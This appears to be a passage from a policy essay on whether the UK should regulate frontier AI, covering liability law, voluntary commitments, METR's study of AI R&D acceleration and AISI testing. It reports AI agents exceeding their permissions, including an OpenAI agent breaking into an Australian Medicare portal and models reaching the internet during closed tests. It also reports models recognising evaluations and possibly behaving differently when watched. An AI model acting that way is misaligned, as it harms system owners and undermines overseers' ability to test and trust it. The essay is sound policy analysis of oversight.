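In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask who will produce the evidence that governments are waiting for. They accept that policy needs evidence, but object to demanding so much proof before regulating that nobody is ever required to collect it. One of their examples is the veto of California's S.B. 1047, in which the governor called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

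Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by forbidding the release of a certain model. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register a frontier model, assess its risks or report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

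They doubt that the information would emerge anyway, because companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on the causes. Companies may even avoid finding out, since lawyers commonly advise keeping dangers out of written messages that an opposing lawyer could read to a jury. A duty to document risks would make this silence unlawful. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

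Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence and compare how far seven jurisdictions had adopted them by February 2025. They credit the UK with just one, its government institute for studying AI. The EU had adopted 14 at least in part.

Casper and colleagues call the risk of wrongly making some companies register a model "practically negligible", because it only means extra paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but independent risk assessments are more demanding, and they did not measure any costs. They argue that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the measures would require. They also reply to the worry that process rules will lead to heavier ones, saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer if legislators respond mainly to information, but a weaker one if a new regulator tends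 to look for more to regulate.

They also draw a parallel with the tobacco industry, whose defenders were still asking for more evidence in 1965. They found that five of the seventeen people who wrote one appeal for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the appeal's claims carefully, but they do not refute them. The appeal asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. A duty to report incidents commits a government to very little, so the two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest.

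Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a deeper objection. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they dismiss attempts to estimate the probability of a disaster from AI that matches human abilities, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, no one can supply a real figure for the 0.2 in the worked example, and a government cannot justify restrictive laws by multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous harm.

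In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example through stronger computer security. Such measures are useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong, and they also protect against models whose developers no national law can reach. Trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile, because a failure at one company would then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and they support some transparency requirements for developers.

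Resilience cannot help with a harm from which there is no recovery, and it depends on defenders knowing what is coming. A hospital can repair its software before attackers get a model like Mythos only if someone tells it early enough what flaws the model can find. Casper and colleagues want disclosure because they take the large risks seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it because they distrust the forecasts. They would differ over whether there should be a power to hold back a model.

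### What a year of waiting teaches in 2026

In the worked example, the danger stayed constant while the government waited. That is hard to believe if models are improving quickly, and they may be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether they are. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

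METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, scores on a combined index of many tests grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research.

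The estimate is uncertain in ways the interval does not capture. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

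If the estimate is right and the pace holds, a government that waits one year for evidence and then takes 18 months to pass a law will see nearly five years' worth of progress at the old rate before the law takes effect. At the lower figure of 1.4, it will see three and a half years' worth. More capable models are not necessarily more dangerous, because safeguards may improve too. But a growing danger would especially weaken the case for waiting, because protection arrives last under that plan. Suppose the yearly probability of harm in the worked example starts at 0.1 and doubles each year. Waiting is then cheapest only when L is below 29, instead of 80, and the enabling act is cheapest from there up to 233.

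METR's work at Anthropic also shows how a developer could learn much more than Parliament from a year of waiting. The study's terms allowed Anthropic to redact confidential information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore got METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them. Koh and Sanguanmoo make a similar assumption in their model, where the firm knows more than the regulator.

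Someone who favours waiting can fairly reply that no law required Anthropic to give METR access, and that METR was willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because it missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So useful evidence can emerge without a legal requirement. But this review came almost four months after the date it assessed, and it covered only one company, which had agreed to the study.

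A different problem for government testers is that their tests may be becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and one recent incident happened during AISI's own testing. Developers therefore often use one AI model to monitor another as it works, checking its actions and its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's pre-release tests, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

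Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this awareness 10 to 15% of the time in audits of its behaviour, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, later examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The company saw so much test awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) without substantial further experiments.

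Test awareness matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but evaluators cannot tell this from a good result. In AISI's tests, two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. AISI called the finding encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation.

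There may be technical ways around this. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its answers. The company warns that without this access, governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Unless a law requires it, developers decide whether to grant this access. Some testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time to study each model before release.

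In the worked example, unreliable tests do more damage than slow ones. Suppose the year of waiting reveals a real danger only half the time, and otherwise the government is falsely reassured and passes no rules for the ten years the danger lasts. The detailed law is then the cheapest option when L exceeds 76. The enabling act is never the cheapest, because ministers who see no danger do not use their powers. This supports rules that improve the evidence, such as a right to test with deeper access, at least as much as it supports a detailed law.

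A government that waits can still learn how regulation works, but only if other jurisdictions regulate first. In 2024 the UK did not know which duties to impose, and it can now watch how the duties in the EU, California and New York work in practice. That evidence comes from companies, courts and regulators, so it does not depend on whether a model can recognise a test.

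## How far existing law reaches the companies that build frontier models

Waiting is less dangerous if developers already face legal consequences for harm their models cause, so the case for waiting depends partly on how much general law can achieve.

There is a good argument that existing law can achieve a lot. Negligence, product safety and discrimination law apply whatever technology caused the harm, so Parliament does not have to predict what AI will do next or define a frontier model. These laws deal with injuries that have happened, whereas a frontier law would rest largely on forecasts. Existing regulators also know their own fields, and a medical regulator can probably judge a diagnostic tool better than a new AI regulator could. The Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* lists product liability, workplace safety, criminal and online safety law among the rules that cover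 harmful AI systems, and it warns businesses that they "cannot shift liability to AI systems". *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Mallesons, likewise advises that organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do.

Few people now argue without reservations that existing law is enough. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, comes close. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in September he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because he thought existing law and a lack of infrastructure already prevented the most extreme form of AI. The economist John Quiggin expresses the intuition behind this view in *We don't need to panic about AI* (2026). He compares the case of an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website with telephone outages that had left Australians unable to call the emergency services. He notes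 that everyone held the telephone companies responsible for the outages, rather than their computers. He is right about blame, but Australian telephone companies have specific legal duties to carry emergency calls, so the comparison gives little support to relying on general law.

In December 2025 the Australian government indicated that it would rely on existing legislation and regulators, according to Thomsons' *Agency reimagined*. In April 2026 its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* still described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. But by November ministers were planning a dedicated regulator.

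### The main bodies of law

The table summarises the position in the UK.

| Body of law | Who can be liable | What a claimant, regulator or prosecutor must prove | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the victim a duty of care | Carelessness that caused injury or another loss that courts compensate | After |
| Product liability | The producer, and sometimes the importer | A defect that caused injury or damaged private property | After |
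| Data protection | Whoever decides how to use personal data, and firms that process it for them | Breach of a duty, with or without harm | Both |
| Consumer law | Businesses dealing with consumers | An unfair or misleading practice | Both, once the practice has begun |
| Equality law | Mainly employers and service providers | Worse treatment of a protected group, or a practice that disadvantages it without justification | Mainly after |
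| Computer misuse | A person or company | Access that the accused intended and knew to be unauthorised | After the access, even without damage |

Negligence is the most flexible of the existing laws that could apply to frontier developers. If a chat assistant tells someone to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas, a court could well find that the developer owed that person a duty of care and breached it. A claim would be harder to win if a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, because English courts seldom hold one party responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. They also rarely award compensation for purely financial loss. A judge would also have to decide what a reasonable frontier developer would do, which is difficult when only a handful exist and their methods change every few months.

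In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. The case later settled without a final ruling on liability. Since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

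Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which probably excludes a model that customers use over the internet. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

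The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so a frontier developer may be liable for a fault in its model when another company builds that model into a system. Once the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove fully.

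These changes substantially help claimants who could never inspect a model themselves. But the directive covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. It excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. It also excludes models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer has not put them on the market. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

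Data protection law does more to prevent harm. A company needs a lawful basis for using personal data, must keep the data secure, and must assess the risks before using it in ways likely to threaten people's rights. The Information Commissioner can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without showing that anyone was hurt. These duties can apply to a foreign developer that offers its services to people in the UK. But they are meant to protect people's data, and a model's ability to find software flaws or help design a pathogen has little to do with whose data the developer used.

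Consumer law applies to developers that sell directly to the public. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court. In the US, the attorney general of Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they broke state consumer law by marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Consumer law is less useful to people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital attacked with a model's help.

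Computer misuse law has the opposite weakness, because it protects strangers but depends on a guilty mind. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires someone to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. A hacker who uses a model meets both requirements, but if the model breaks in on its own, there may be no person who does. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face "harm without malicious intent" in the title of *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). English prosecutors would have the same difficulty with other offences. For example, James Arnott of the law firm Pinsent Masons told Breese that AI agents appear incapable of being liable for fraud.

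### A biased recruitment tool

The fictional accountancy firm in the UK's 2024 response shows how existing law deals with an ordinary harm. Suppose the firm bought its recruitment tool from a software vendor that built it on a frontier model, and a fault in the model makes the tool mark down applicants from one ethnic group. A rejected applicant can take the firm to an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010. She need not show that anyone meant to discriminate. If she shows that the tool put her group at a disadvantage, the firm must justify using it.

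The vendor and the developer face much less legal risk. Equality law can reach a company that knowingly helps an employer to discriminate, but neither of them knew about the fault. The employer therefore pays, although it may not know which model the tool uses. It can try to recover its losses from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer, but either contract may exclude or cap such claims. Any cost that reaches the developer may be too small to encourage it to fix the fault.

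Regulators and courts have begun to apply existing law to the suppliers of AI tools as well as the employers that use them. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office reported on its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, and made almost 300 recommendations without waiting for an applicant to sue. The same year, a US federal judge ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that a man could sue Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. But both examples concern vendors, and the developer of an underlying general-purpose model is one step further from the hiring decision.

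### Liability and regulation compared

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed a way to choose between lawsuits and safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to administer. Lawsuits work well if the company knows its own risks best, can afford to compensate its victims, and expects them to sue.

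An ordinary injury fits this description. If a chat assistant's bad advice on wiring burns a user, the developer is well placed to know how often its model makes such mistakes, and it can easily pay damages. The user knows which assistant gave the advice. The courts also have to act only when someone is hurt, while a regulator would have to examine thousands of possible mistakes in advance. The recruitment case fits less well, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool sorted her application, let alone that it was biased. Ordinary harms can therefore go without a remedy too, so occasional audits are a sensible supplement to lawsuits.

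A developer's ability to pay damages matters most when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the probability of a £1 million injury by one percentage point, making it worth £10,000 to society. A developer that could pay in full, and would have an 80% chance of losing a lawsuit if the injury happened, would save £8,000 in expected damages by adopting the safeguard, so it would have nearly the right incentive.

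Suppose another safeguard would reduce the probability of a £500 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, which makes it worth £500 million to society. If the developer can pay at most £50 billion, and there is an even chance that a court would hold it liable, the safeguard saves it only £25 million in expected damages. A developer that cared only about damages would spend no more than that on the safeguard. Even a developer that could pay the full £500 billion would save only £250 million. Real managers also care about their reputations and about preventing deaths, so the calculation exaggerates the problem.

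A lawsuit may also be less likely after a catastrophe than after an ordinary injury such as a burn. Investigators might not be able to tell which model helped create a pathogen, or might find that the criminal used several. The developer would blame the criminal, and the catastrophe might leave the courts unable to hear the claims.

The strongest argument for relying on existing law here comes from Shavell's question about knowledge. Developers generally know more about their models than any official does, as METR's redacted study of Anthropic illustrated, and that alone would favor leaving the choice of safeguards to them. But a developer with little to fear from the courts has less reason to act on what it knows, and governments may know more about some parts of the risk, such as the capabilities of terrorist groups. There are also so few frontier developers that the cost of administration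 is a weaker objection to regulating them than to regulating AI in general.

Shavell concluded that liability and safety rules should usually operate together, with the rules making up for lawsuits that would never be brought. That still leaves room for giving courts a larger role. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger, uninsurable disaster could easily have happened. The developer would then pay for the risk it had taken while it still could. This is an ingenious answer to the problem of payment, but it works only if somebody has suffered a smaller loss and sued. English courts also award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

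### The Medicare breach

Australia had something close to Weil's smaller case in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was working on a request to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

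OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for public tip-offs. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. According to the email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

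The most obvious law was the Commonwealth Criminal Code, which makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* describes the Australian computer offences as technology-neutral and focused on intent and outcome. In this case, the focus on intent seems to have mattered more than the neutrality. The law firm Sparke Helmore warned in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, written about OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier incidents, that prosecutors must prove a person intended the access, which could be difficult if a model acted on its own. The lawyer Blaine Hattie made the same point about Medicare in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calling AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so a prosecutor would need to show what OpenAI or its staff intended or knew.

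The facts gave even less basis for applying privacy law. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to protect the personal information they hold and to notify people of serious breaches. If the agent took no personal information, the duty to notify did not arise, and it would normally fall on the agency that held the data anyway. A recent right to sue applies only if someone's privacy was seriously invaded. It is hard to identify any existing law that clearly required OpenAI to tell the government what had happened.

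Someone suing for negligence could plausibly have argued that OpenAI was careless. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented such break-ins simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission said that the agents had been carrying out instructions, according to Insurance Business' *After Medicare breach, US regulator says AI makers should carry the liability* (2026). But a claimant also needs a loss that the courts will compensate, and ministers described the direct effects as minor. After a near miss of this kind, a court would therefore have little compensation to which it could add punitive damages.

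In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said of OpenAI's Medicare breach that there would "obviously be legal consequences". The main consequences so far have been political. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

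On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, and announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The breach was one reason for the change, but ministers had already forecast national AI standards for 2027. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. British law already has such offences for bribery and fraud, but they require a person connected with the company to have committed the underlying crime. The Australian offence would depend on the model's conduct instead, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a person had a guilty mind.

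A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Of the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, up to 54 passed before the company's security team recorded the breach. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by almost four weeks. To shorten it further, the law would also have had to require OpenAI to monitor its own agents, a duty to prevent harm that goes well beyond reporting it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes liability and redress in its list of ten gaps.

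### Copyright and superintelligence

Narayan argued in September that copyright law applies before a dangerous model exists. He said the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass people and escape their control, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

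John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other material without permission, they risk a civil lawsuit from its owners, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. A developer that can afford the licences could therefore train any model it liked, however dangerous. Buyers also said that, apart from laws for particular sectors and general emergency powers, nothing in UK law was written specifically for frontier models.

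The courts have not settled even the copyright question. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court then rejected a claim of secondary infringement because it found that the model did not store the copyrighted works. Schmid knew of no leading case on training with copyrighted material. He also said that superintelligence "is not a defined legal concept".

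Copyright law may well discourage training in Britain. The think tank Onward, which wants the rules relaxed, complains in *Permission to Learn* that the current ones lead major developers, including British ones, to train their models abroad. But Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that training done wholly outside the UK may be difficult to challenge in UK courts, and Shemtov, in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues against extending UK rules to such training. Companies that train abroad can still offer the finished models to British customers. Since the leading developers are foreign, a ban on training in Britain would do little to change the risk to people who live there.

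Britain is short of infrastructure in 2026, but the government is trying to end the shortage. Narayan put British data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he would like it to grow by the end of the decade so that the country could build some AI capability of its own. His department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and Breese cites forecasts of 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, so nobody can say when in that expansion the supposed ban would lapse.

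## Whether voluntary commitments can do the work of law

A frontier developer has little to fear from the courts over a catastrophe, so a government that chooses not to legislate depends heavily on developers' promises.

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The original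 wording covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it didn't apply to a company that stayed just behind the leader. The September 2023 version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

Companies published safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Anthropic's, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, covered nine areas. The summit added a plan for governments to test models before release, but its published statement did not commit any named company to submit every new model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in 2024 that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

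In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to state what level of risk they would find intolerable, with each company setting that level for itself. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and PoliticsHome reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made a similar deal with the White House in 2026.

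| Arrangement | What the company gives | What it gets | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Testing, security measures and public reporting | Political goodwill and influence over later rules | No penalty, and nobody has the job of noticing |
| Seoul commitments and safety frameworks | Published limits, and possibly delays to its own models | A reputation for care, and freedom to choose and revise the limits | Criticism from staff, customers and journalists |
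| Testing by AISI | Early access to models | Free expert testing, including of national security risks | AISI loses sight of the model |
| Testing by CAISI | Early access to models | The same, plus better relations with its home government | No set penalty, but Washington has other means of pressure |

The UK and US arrangements are similar on paper, but in June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models. An American developer therefore has a much stronger reason to satisfy CAISI, the US body, than AISI, its UK counterpart.

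### The case for relying on promises

Voluntary testing can start quickly. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and AISI published its findings six days later. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025.

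Testers also need the developer's help, which may include a version of the model without its safeguards or an engineer who can explain an odd result. A company that resents the test can choose to provide little beyond the model. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. A company can also replace an outdated test in a week, without waiting for a change in regulation.

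It is hard to say how much a law would reduce this cooperation. Wang and colleagues note that both voluntary and mandatory AI policies are too recent to have produced much evidence about which works better. Aviation offers a partial guide. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots on behalf of the aviation regulator, because pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. This suggests that fear of punishment does discourage candour. But the United States addressed the problem by separating the collection of reports from enforcement, and it kept the rules binding.

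The AI minister has a different argument for putting institutions ahead of statutes. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He is right that a law without inspectors is weak, but Parliament created those inspectors by statute and let them enter mills without the owner's consent. AISI has the expertise that the early factory laws lacked, but it still needs AI companies to agree to give it access.

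### How well companies have kept their word

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company paid outsiders to report flaws. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

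The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models.

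These figures measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without reporting that it had, and it may have sound reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produced either.

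The result is more favourable to voluntary commitments than the average suggests, because most of the low scorers were not frontier developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the main American developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories did well because the promises already suited the way they worked. If so, those companies would have done most of what they promised anyway, and the commitments would do least to restrain a developer that did not already want to behave well.

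Later evidence is mixed. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks at the end of 2025, although the Seoul commitments had 20 signatories and a deadline of February that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, which led 60 British parliamentarians to accuse the company of breaking its Seoul promise. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, gave no company an overall grade above C+, and none above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The grades partly reflect the institute's own view of what companies should do, so they are weaker evidence of whether companies keep their commitments.

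A company can also keep a promise to allow testing and still decide for itself how to act on the results. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a peer telling the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The release was not necessarily reckless, since testers can usually find some way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic may have fixed the worst of them. But nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether it had done enough.

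### A release without a British test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model at the time, on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved partners, with some safeguards relaxed. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that AISI had not received the model for testing, though comparable American organisations had. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

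Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its launch announcement, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The Cabinet Office, which answered questions about AISI, did not criticise Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

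Britain imposed no penalty and had no power to impose one. It is unclear whether Anthropic broke a promise, because the public pledges do not say that AISI must see every model, nor do they say whether a launch to a few selected partners counts as a release. Wang and colleagues had recommended that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. Without agreed evidence, nobody can establish a breach, and the company may not even face bad publicity.

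The dispute widened later in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. The reason given was that "they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 12 October, after weeks of lobbying, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its access. But he told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

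The Next Web had suggested judging the affair by what happened at the next launch. AISI did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, so the omission looks more like an interruption than a permanent change. But AISI had lost its access without warning, and a minister had to use diplomacy to restore it. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) calls the arrangement "a system of patronage".

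Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Compulsory testing would work well against a developer that was merely reluctant, but it is less clear that it would have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain, so a duty to submit models before selling them there would not have applied. And if the US government tells an American company to withhold a model and the British government orders the company to hand it over, the company will probably obey its own government. The episode shows that AISI's access is fragile, partly because of the US government, which no British statute can bind.

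### What companies reveal about themselves

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The voluntary system deserves some credit for this, because outsiders would probably never have learned of many of these cases otherwise. In September, Anthropic published a similar review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

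The companies chose what to look for and what to count, and a developer that searches billions of past runs will find more incidents than one that searches none. These numbers therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents are almost five times as dangerous. Voluntary disclosure may put the most open company at a disadvantage, because its rivals can stay quiet and look safer. A common duty to report incidents would reduce this disadvantage and make the counts easier to compare. It would also set a deadline for reporting, which OpenAI did not have in the Medicare case.

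METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a better example of what voluntary scrutiny can achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

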